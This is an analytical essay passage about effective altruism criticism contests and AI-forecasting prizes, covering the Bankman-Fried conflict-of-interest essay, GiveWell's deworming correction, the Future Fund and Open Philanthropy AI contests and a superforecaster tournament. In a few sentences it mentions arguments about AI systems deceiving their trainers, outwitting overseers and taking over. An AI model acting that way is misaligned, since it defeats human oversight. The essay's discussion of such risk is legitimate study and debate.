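By any of these rules, most of the winners were about something other than the movement as a whole, and half of the $40,000 in the last row went to Gloor. So the commenter was right about the general pattern, but the other winners weren't all mild. Sempere's essay, which falls outside all three counts, criticized the movement's largest funder.

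### The entry about Sam Bankman-Fried

A pseudonymous author with no affiliation to the movement finished *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* (2022) on 31 August, the day before the deadline. The essay was about Sam Bankman-Fried, whose charitable fund was paying for the contest. It argued that a movement funded partly by a cryptocurrency fortune had strong incentives to think well of cryptocurrency and of the man who had made the fortune. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement, had presented Bankman-Fried as an example to follow and described his donations at length, but the author had never seen anyone flag them as a possible conflict of interest.

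The author then argued that an ethical or legal scandal around Bankman-Fried would also hurt the movement, which gave its members an incentive to defend his reputation, play down criticism and censor themselves, perhaps without noticing. As far as the author could tell, the only safeguards were forum debates and invitations to criticise, which were nowhere near enough. The author also admitted feeling some pressure not to antagonise a jury of effective altruists, but reported trying not to water down the argument.

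The entry won no prize, but one judge included it, with some hesitation, in a list of entries that had deserved attention or come close to winning. The judge disagreed with some of its claims but thought that depending on a few donors was an important risk. FTX collapsed in November, the month after the results came out. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried before the end of the year, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

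A reader who searched for *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* after the collapse commented that the essay hadn't forecast fraud but had still gained in importance. The author couldn't have known about the fraud, but did foresee how exposed the movement would be to a scandal and why its members might be slow to look for one. A reader of the contest results came closer to the question of wrongdoing. That reader asked why effective altruists were so incurious about where Bankman-Fried's money came from, and asked whether some of it was fees from scams and money laundering, but allowed that there might be a perfectly good explanation.

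The judges therefore passed over an argument about incentives, not a warning of fraud, and the argument would have been just as sound if FTX had been honest. One weakness was that the author gave reasons why people might keep quiet about Bankman-Fried but didn't try to show that anyone had, and called the question of actual effects "almost secondary". One commenter objected that every source of money brings conflicts, since ten big donors from ten industries would only spread them around and a charity that lives on small donations has to do what looks good. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a movement free of conflicts, but the author had said that was impossible and asked first for openness about conflicts.

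A prize awarded five or six weeks before the collapse would have come too late to give anyone much protection. It is still awkward that the judges were deciding whether to spend Bankman-Fried's money on criticism of him. There is no evidence that this swayed them, but it is the sort of conflict the author had in mind.

The scandal made the movement's critics more confident. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, wrote that the charges intensified existing criticisms and suspicions. MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, he had betrayed both his customers and the movement.

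### Shallow and deep critiques

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a very long forum post arguing that the movement was open to shallow critiques but closed to deep ones. The post defined shallow critiques as small technical adjustments written in the movement's own language. Deep critiques suggest that something large has to change, or challenge prominent people and their ideas, and they may mark the critic as an outsider. The post argued that a movement that listens only to shallow critiques keeps getting better at following a narrow path that may not be the best one.

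The distinction is useful, but it combines several things that don't always occur together. Sempere used the movement's own style of cost-effectiveness estimate to criticise its most powerful funder. Gloor questioned its moral foundations without threatening anybody's job. The anonymous group also had more in common with Alexander than the distinction implies, since both expected people to resist criticism that lowers a particular person's standing. A forum commenter who had tried criticising the movement similarly reported that people would happily discuss an error in a formula, but that a critic who hurt someone's feelings could expect social and professional consequences. The commenter admitted that this picture might be completely wrong.

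### What GiveWell changed

The best-documented change came from a critique that was shallow in this sense. GiveWell directs money to programmes that treat children for parasitic worms, largely because a trial in Kenya suggested that treated children earn more as adults. In 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, noticed that GiveWell's model assumed this benefit would last for 40 years without shrinking. But surveys of the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment had found a smaller benefit each time. The contest's judges gave the critique an honourable mention and $1,000.

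Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied that the critics were right about the problem but had overstated its size. They had started the decline from the average of the three surveys, but a benefit that shrinks over time must start above its average and end below it. McGuire and his colleagues later accepted this as reasonable and lowered their estimate of the lost value from 60–70% to 10–30%. Cohen calculated that if GiveWell had made the correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. This is a hypothetical change to past grants, not money that the critique redirected.

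GiveWell finished its correction in 2023. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that the three surveys could reflect either a constant benefit measured imprecisely or a shrinking one. GiveWell had always been sceptical of the trial. Before seeing the data, it would have expected deworming to raise income by about 1%, and the trial's finding of roughly 10% raised that estimate only to 1.4%.

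If the benefit is constant, its total value over a working life is 0.115 on the model's scale. If it shrinks, the modelled benefit is 1.6% after 10 years, 1.5% after 15 and 1.3% after 20, and the total value is 0.093. Cohen gave the two interpretations equal weight, which yields 0.104, about 10% below the old figure. The equal weighting was a judgement call. A quick review of ten other studies of childhood programmes hadn't helped much, since three suggested shrinking effects, two suggested growing ones and five were mixed.

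The correction changed little in practice. Miranda Kaplan, of GiveWell's communications staff, wrote that it wouldn't affect most funding decisions. It mattered in a few borderline places. The estimate for a programme in Lagos fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times the value of giving people cash, which put it below GiveWell's bar of about ten. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) reports that the organisation granted another $4.4 million in March 2024 for deworming in four countries.

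The critique had a larger effect on how GiveWell looks for mistakes. It helped prompt the Change Our Mind Contest. GiveWell announced the contest in September 2022 and did the judging itself. To qualify, an entry had to propose a change that could materially alter one of GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell received 49 such entries and paid for all of them, from $500 for taking part to $20,000 for each of two first prizes. It also gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest, twenty times what the institute's researchers had won in the earlier contest. The total came to $119,500, almost exactly what the earlier contest had paid for criticism of the entire movement.

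Noah Haber won one of the two first prizes for describing a problem with always funding the programmes with the highest estimates. Some estimates are too high by chance, more often when the evidence is poor, so the programmes chosen this way tend to do worse than expected. GiveWell had known about the problem for years without fully dealing with it. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for a review of water chlorination, which GiveWell expected to change one programme's estimate by 5–10%. Alex Bates, the biggest winner of the earlier contest, won another $5,000.

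GiveWell's staff picked out 100 separate suggestions from the entries and tracked what they planned to do about each. They expected some money to move between programmes but no charity to join or leave their recommended list. The EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists two later follow-ups, a response to an entry on iron fortification in India and a plan for handling uncertainty in the models.

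It is unclear how much of this the 2022 criticism contest caused. The Happier Lives Institute was already replicating GiveWell's analysis and might well have published its findings anyway. GiveWell was also unusually easy to correct because it publishes its models, so a critic can point to a number and GiveWell can replace it. Few arguments about AI risk use published numerical models. Cotra's forecast was an exception, which may be one reason Jennifer Lin could write such a focused review of it.

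### Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism

The critiques of the movement's two most powerful organisations had much less visible effect. Open Philanthropy had already stopped its criminal justice programme, so Sempere's essay couldn't have prompted that decision. At most, as Alexander suggested, the organisation could reform whatever had let the programme run for so long. An Open Philanthropy employee, acting in a personal capacity, reposted Alexander's essay on the forum, including its remarks about the grants. That is a sign of tolerance, but it doesn't show how the organisation now decides when to end a programme.

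Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged that the movement benefits when people hold its important organisations to account. One judge hoped somebody would repeat the exercise regularly, and noted that the anonymous critic could be so thorough largely because the centre was open about its record. The critique gave readers a list of past problems, which is useful as a baseline only if somebody checks later problems against it.

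The organisers wrote that criticisms are useful only if they lead to changes, and asked readers to tell them about any. Leech noticed that many entrants repeated points from as far back as 2011, which might mean that the movement ignores its critics or that critics don't read one another. He announced a public "bug tracker" to keep track of valid criticisms.

The judges did set a deadline for one winning entry, a second critique by Sempere of an organisation they didn't name. He had persuaded them that keeping it private would do more good than publishing it. They awarded it $1,000 and encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation hadn't dealt with the main points.

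## Prizes for changing funders' minds about AI, 2022–2023

The judges of the criticism contest rewarded entries for changing their minds, but they hadn't published their beliefs beforehand, so nobody outside the panel could check whether their minds had changed. On 23 September 2022, a week before the winners came out, the fund paying for that contest announced a prize that avoided this problem. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) put numbers on the fund's beliefs about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change those numbers enough.

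The people running the fund wanted outsiders to test the judgement calls behind its spending on AI. They thought it quite possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", that it deserved even more money, or that they were working on the wrong parts of it, and they strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. The answer could lead them to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They were also testing prizes as a way of giving money away. Some people said that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered to, and a large prize might show whether this was true.

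### What an entrant had to achieve

The fund counted AGI as having arrived once AI could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or had changed the world as profoundly as that would. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and others at the fund may have disagreed. He described them as odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against a claim, not as results from a statistical model. In the table, "catastrophe" means that humanity loses control of AGI and, as a result, goes extinct or loses much of its future potential.

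| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | (not offered) |

Beckstead put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 20%. An entrant who persuaded him to lower it to 10% would win $500,000, and one who persuaded him to go below 3% would win $1.5 million. Entrants could also win the smaller sum by getting him up to 45%, or the larger by getting him above 75%.

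Converting the percentages to odds shows how strong the arguments had to be. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To lower Beckstead's estimate from 20% to 10%, an entrant needed evidence 2.25 times as likely if AGI wasn't coming by 2043 as if it was. Getting below 3% took evidence about eight times as likely. Raising the estimate to 45% took evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2043 as if it wasn't, and raising it to 75% took evidence 12 times as likely. Sceptics therefore needed slightly weaker evidence than people who thought Beckstead wasn't worried enough, and the same is true of the thresholds for catastrophe.

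The fund also promised prizes to entrants who did not change anyone's mind that much. It would pay $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, or for a standard critique of its position. It would award at least six prizes in all, with $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 for each of the next few.

Nuño Sempere, the critic of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants, disliked the thresholds because they gave people with mixed evidence a reason to present only one side of it. Two entries that each moved Beckstead part of the way might also earn nothing, although the rules let the fund split a prize between them. Sempere wanted the fund to pay in proportion to the size of each shift. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had judged the criticism contest, replied that small shifts are worth much less than they seem. If a funder that divides its money evenly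 between two kinds of project becomes one percentage point more confident in one of them, it moves about 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good than before. After a ten-point shift, it moves 10% of its budget and that money does 10% more good, so a shift ten times as large is worth a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns for each kind of project. Sempere accepted that big shifts might be worth far more to the fund, but still thought that paying for information was harder to distort than paying for changed minds.

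### Who would decide

Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants "could reasonably doubt" that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. They therefore planned to have Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, choose a panel of superforecasters to look for entries that the panel would have rewarded but the fund had not. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the large prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such entrant for each of the three questions. The panel could also add winners of the smaller prizes.

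Using superforecasters as judges was a better safeguard than anything in the criticism contest, where insiders had made every decision. But an entrant who convinced the superforecasters and not the fund was guaranteed only $200,000, even for an argument that should have won $1.5 million. The superforecasters would also see only a selection of the entries with nominations or many upvotes. Most of those votes would come from forums where people already worried about AI, and one commenter expected this to introduce a large bias.

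The fund made the final decision on everything else. Its staff didn't promise to read every entry, explain their decisions or hear appeals, and they planned to rely partly on people they trusted to point out entries worth reading. A reader objected that the fund would miss good work by unknown writers. According to this reader, about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy competition had received almost no attention on the forum, and the judges found them only because they had committed to reading everything. David Thorstad, a philosopher who had won an honourable mention in the criticism contest, asked for some judges who were less worried about AI. The fund judged the prize itself because it wanted to correct its own probabilities. Fin Moorhouse had given a similar defence of using a panel of insiders in the earlier contest.

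### What readers thought would go wrong

Beckstead invited people to predict why the prize might fail. The most popular reply came from Oliver Habryka, who had begun an entry arguing that the risk was higher than 15%. Habryka assumed that Beckstead had already read most of the same arguments, so some other belief must explain their disagreement. Entrants couldn't tell which belief, because the fund had published its conclusions without the beliefs they depended on. Beckstead pointed to an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability, and said that good reasons to change those numbers would probably change his mind.

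Yonatan Cale worried that entrants might guess wrong and attack arguments that nobody at the fund believed, and that the staff might then take the unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that they were right. In that case, the contest would have been a particularly persuasive defence of the fund's reputation, even if nobody had intended it as one.

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that experts had already criticised the research behind Beckstead's views, apparently without much effect. Open Philanthropy had paid for outside reviews of its reports on AI. One report, by Tom Davidson, considered whether the world economy might start growing by 30% a year, and the economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of such explosive growth at "Like 0% low". But Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written that after all this examination he believed more strongly that this could be the most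 important century in history, so a sceptical expert might see little reason to write another critique. Davidson replied that he had answered every review, and that nostalgebraist made several of them sound harsher than they were. Some reviewers had questioned the precision of an estimate without saying it was too high. Davidson's correction is fair, but it doesn't apply to Vollrath, who plainly rejected the conclusion.

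Other readers thought the questions were too narrow. Michael Dickens pointed out that nobody could win by showing that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, although the announcement listed this as one of three mistakes the fund might be making. Dickens also thought it would be far easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of making AI safe by a factor of ten than to move its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 1.5%, even though both changes would affect the value of its grants equally. Beckstead answered that the team had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

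The three-month deadline had a similar drawback. A commenter called Linch thought it suited people who already had a counterargument in mind or in writing, but that three months was too short to develop the best objections if they were still confused or didn't exist yet.

In the comments on *Change Their Minds, Win Money*, a notice on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Sam Duncan argued that even critical entries would draw clever people's attention to AI and away from problems like climate change. Duncan also objected to one very rich man shaping public debate to fit his own concerns. Another philosopher joked about offering the judges a share of the winnings if they adjusted their probabilities. Trevor Klee, who entered the contest, disputed that anyone could give an exact probability for AGI by 2043. In reply, one of the organisers conceded that such numbers were inexact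 and less scientific than the work of the UN's climate panel.

Many of the objections came from people who thought Beckstead's numbers were too low. Greg Colbourn believed that existing writing already justified putting the chance of catastrophe above 35%, and suspected that prestigious philanthropies were uncomfortable with predictions of doom. The fund was more moderate than many people in its community, so a prize judged by its staff could disappoint critics on both sides.

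When a reader asked how likely it was that anyone would win, Beckstead replied that the team was very unsure and mentioned that people were betting on the question at Manifold, a prediction market. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's staff resigned. In a personal update to the announcement, Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes.

### Open Philanthropy takes over the idea

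Within weeks, another funder, Open Philanthropy, promised a new competition in the same spirit, partly so that people who had started entries wouldn't lose their work (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of them commented that he would almost certainly never have written his entry without a prize or other financial incentive. He had also noticed that a later prize gave him a reason to withhold information so that his entry would look more original, though he had published it anyway.

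Open Philanthropy opened the contest on 10 March 2023 and closed it on 31 May. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on one of two questions:

- What is the probability that somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If somebody develops it by 2070, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe because humanity loses control of it?

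This time the contest set no thresholds for changes in probability. Six winners would share $225,000 regardless, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. After an initial screening for good faith, the judges would pick at least 24 finalists and then the winners. Two-thirds of the decision depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. A change of belief could mean a new central estimate or a different spread of probabilities around the old one. An essay could also help by identifying a crux worth researching.

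The judges all worked at Open Philanthropy, some on global health and some on the long-term future. The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not write for one judge's opinions. They published the range of the panel's beliefs, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The ends of the first range match the two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000, and the second range is wider than the gap between the equivalent thresholds. So colleagues at one funder already disagreed by more than an entrant would have had to move Beckstead to win that prize. This is hard to reconcile with groupthink in its simplest form, where everyone settles on the same answer. Still, even the panel's lowest figure, 5%, is a very high probability for a disaster on that scale.

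Thorstad again asked for outside judges, this time explicitly because of groupthink. He said social scientists would expect a homogeneous, self-selecting group that does much of its talking online to reinforce its own opinions, and would think the contest likely to do the same. Jason Schukraft replied that he shared the concern and hoped the contest would be "one small push against groupthink at Open Phil". He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, and he saw a risk that judges would miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. Even so, Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges and decided against them, because the contest was meant to update its own staff's thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view.

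Another commenter defended that choice. If the panel included, say, a social conservative, an entrant might win by persuading her with arguments that nobody at Open Philanthropy found convincing, and the funder would learn nothing. Thorstad answered by distinguishing arguments a funder finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. A foundation that wanted the second kind would normally fill most of the panel with leading researchers, keep one or two seats for its own staff, and allow at least six months for original work. Both sides had a point, and Open Philanthropy could have used both kinds of panel, as the Future Fund had planned to. The contest it ran could show which arguments its staff found persuasive, but not whether they judged arguments well.

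### The winning arguments

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and remarked that they were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges.

*AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023), which won a first prize, used the bond market to infer what investors expected from AI. Its argument relies on the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, and less reason to save if they expect it to make them enormously rich, since they will have plenty of money anyway. Either expectation would lead lenders to demand a higher real interest rate.

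A standard formula in economics expresses this as r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add eight percentage points to the interest rate. An annual risk of extinction adds to ρ, because people care less about a future they may not see.

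But 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The EMH in the paper's title is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. The low rates are stronger evidence against short timelines for readers who place more trust in that theory.

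Critics attacked several steps of the argument. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that an investor who expects AGI soon can't get rich by betting on it. The money stays tied up until the investor is dead or so wealthy that the winnings hardly matter, so such investors have little reason to correct the price. Matthew Barnett suggested that news of AGI might even lower interest rates, if people rushed to invest so as not to miss out on the gains. Another reader was surprised that the judges valued the essay so highly, since it seemed obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, an unsuccessful entrant, defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake had a strong incentive to be right. The argument is probably best taken as evidence of what investors believed, and its value as evidence about AI depends on whether they had thought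 about the subject at all.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for criticizing an analogy between AI development and human evolution. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They point to humans, who went from being one more kind of ape to dominating the planet in a very short time by evolution's standards. Pope replied that humans made this leap because they began passing large amounts of knowledge to their children, so each generation started far ahead of the last. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. He argued that AI developers don't throw away what their systems learn, so they can't cause a similar leap by starting to keep it. Pope then considered two ways in which an AI system's abilities might still jump, and argued that people could manage both.

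In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, a reader called Max H objected that the size of the jump mattered less than the level of ability at which it happened. A system around human level could think about its own training and deceive the people in charge of it, so even a small improvement might let it outwit them. Pope's argument weakens one reason to expect a sudden leap, but it doesn't show that a gradual rise to human level would be safe.

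Alex Bates, who had already won the most money in the criticism contest, took a third prize with another study of uncertainty. Bates used a survey in which people estimated the probability of each step on the way to an AI catastrophe. The essay's main figure depended on averaging odds geometrically, which gives more weight to low estimates than an ordinary average does. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric average of their odds gives about 9%. One reader thought Bates should have reported the ordinary average, which was 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric method, which he said had the better record in forecasting, but criticised Bates for treating people's answers about each step as independent. Somebody who is pessimistic about one step is likely to be pessimistic about the next, and multiplying the steps separately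 leaves out that correlation.

The remaining prizes also went to essays on the second question. David Wheaton argued that AI systems had less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default, Zach Freitas-Groff used comparable past events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover, and Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people was probably existentially safe. By Sanders's count, five of the six winners were about risk and only the essay on interest rates was about timing. He found this disappointing for everyone who had written on the first question. His own entry, listed on the contest's forum page, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%.

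### How far the judges moved

The first commenter under the results asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its views, since the winners suggested that it was now less worried. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Open Philanthropy had been looking for the best challenges to its opinions, so the winners unsurprisingly disagreed with them.

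That answer is candid, and it fits the caveats in the announcement. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The main criterion was how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, but the judges had to pick six winners even if the best of the 135 entries moved them only slightly. The answer makes it doubtful that any of the six would have won one of the Future Fund's large prizes.

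Another reader asked whether any judge had changed an estimate, seen a concept more clearly or found a new crux, the effects the organisers had said they wanted. Nobody in the thread replied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, complained that hardly anyone would know what to do with the results without knowing which points the judges had found useful. He expected most of the effort by entrants and judges to go to waste. Open Philanthropy had published the range of its judges' probabilities before the contest, and could easily have answered both of them by publishing the range again afterwards.

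No public record attributes a later change in the funder's estimates or grants to the contest. Schukraft's announcement mentions none. The grant record, Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), lists only the amount ($225,000), the purpose, the winners' names and the category, potential risks from advanced AI. Staff may have changed their minds without recording it. Even a visible change would have been hard to trace to an essay, because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the contest opened and many people were revising their expectations that spring.

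Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for a report from outside the contest. The report covered a 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters, whose results Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's later research. This commitment, made before the contest opened, was 28 times the contest's prize money.

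## The 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on threats to humanity argued with superforecasters. The institute recorded how much the participants' probabilities changed.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, planned the tournament with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled that they could find no systematic survey of expert opinion on these threats. Many people relied on a table of personal estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

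### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The organisers recruited experts by writing to existential risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts judged the applicants' publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements.

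About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers warned that the experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. One reader noticed that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The tournament therefore can't show what a typical AI researcher believed, but its comparison of people close to the AI risk community with outsiders is more useful for judging the charge of groupthink.

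### Four rounds of forecasts

Karger and his colleagues spent about six months defining the questions, because "AI risk" can mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone argued and revised again. In the last round, participants saw what other teams had predicted and why, and could revise their forecasts once more.

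The tournament had 59 questions. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 and encouraged people to discuss more. Teams wrote summaries of their arguments, and prizes rewarded good explanations as well as accuracy.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Forecasters can easily be rewarded for accuracy once the answer is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and the lowest score wins. The organisers could reward accuracy in this general way for questions about 2024 and 2030, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already described slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments suit this subject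 badly.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant gave a probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions of others' answers came closest scored best. For example, if the median expert said 12% and the median superforecaster said 2%, someone who predicted 10% and 3% would score better than someone who predicted 30% and 1%, whatever either of them believed.

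Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that if the others are careful and want to be accurate, the best way to guess their answer is to work out what the evidence supports. In an earlier randomised experiment, it produced forecasts about as accurate as Brier scoring did. But the reasoning fails if the others share a mistake, because a participant who spots the mistake still earns more by predicting it. This is a weakness in a study that people would use to argue about groupthink. However, dissenters could report an unpopular probability of their own without losing money, as long as they predicted the popular one correctly.

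Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' answers, and in both groups the better predictors tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. These results seem to favour the sceptics, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and the superforecasters did better only at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just have known what their friends thought.

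### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on particular dangers, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
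| Any other pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about everything in the table. The gap on AI extinction is much larger in percentage points than the gap on nuclear extinction, but the ratios are almost the same. On extinction from engineered pathogens the ratio was far higher. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk 140 times the superforecasters'. (Because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked some of the pathogen questions only in a survey afterwards. One biology expert partly blamed the restrictions on what people could discuss for failing to persuade the superforecasters.)

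So an echo chamber specific to AI can't fully explain the gap. Specialists may know more about their own danger, or people who fear a danger may be more likely to specialise in it. Karger also mentioned that a person's beliefs about different risks tended to be correlated, which might reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Still, many of the experts on other dangers came through the same existential risk organisations, so they aren't a fully independent check on the AI specialists.

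According to the teams' written summaries, participants with low forecasts pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been too optimistic before, and that human-level AI might need new breakthroughs. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. One team observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to peoples with no outside contact, and another doubted that an AI system would bother to search every small island and jungle village. Participants with high forecasts stressed how quickly AI and computing power were improving, and suggested that AI might cause a nuclear war or release a new pathogen.

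The point about remote villages is a good reason to doubt literal extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It also has no bearing on a future in which AI takes permanent control and leaves people alive. The tournament had no question about that outcome, although many people who worry about AI would count it as an existential catastrophe.

Part of the gap was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded put extinction by 2100 at 1% if somebody built AGI by 2070, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that condition. The AI experts who responded went from 2% to 6%. When the survey extended the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters said 3% and the experts 7%, which made the ratio between the groups much smaller. But only about two dozen AI experts answered these questions, and the survey defined extinction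 more loosely than the tournament had.

The two groups also agreed more about how to divide resources than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different dangers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when the final survey asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers.

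### Months of argument, little movement

Four months of discussion hardly changed anything. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had earlier called this their most puzzling scientific result. It is more puzzling because, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the two sides often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. (Both turned out to have underestimated it, the superforecasters especially, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later reported.)

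Scott Alexander, who had defended specific criticism during the 2022 contest, doubted that the superforecasters had engaged with the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he suggested that many participants had never properly encountered it, and that even some of the "AI experts" might have been people who built robot arms. He thought even a smart person couldn't absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. One of his readers replied that the argument isn't that hard to understand, and that people may have understood it and found it implausible.

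Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had a similar experience. Many of the other superforecasters thought recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematics of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had other doubts that never came up.

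McCluskey also thought the organisers should have dropped most of the 59 questions and concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion rounds lasted nearly three months, but he thought they produced little after the first couple of weeks. He hadn't seen much evidence that either group knew a lot he didn't, and wondered whether most of the updates were "the blind leading the blind".

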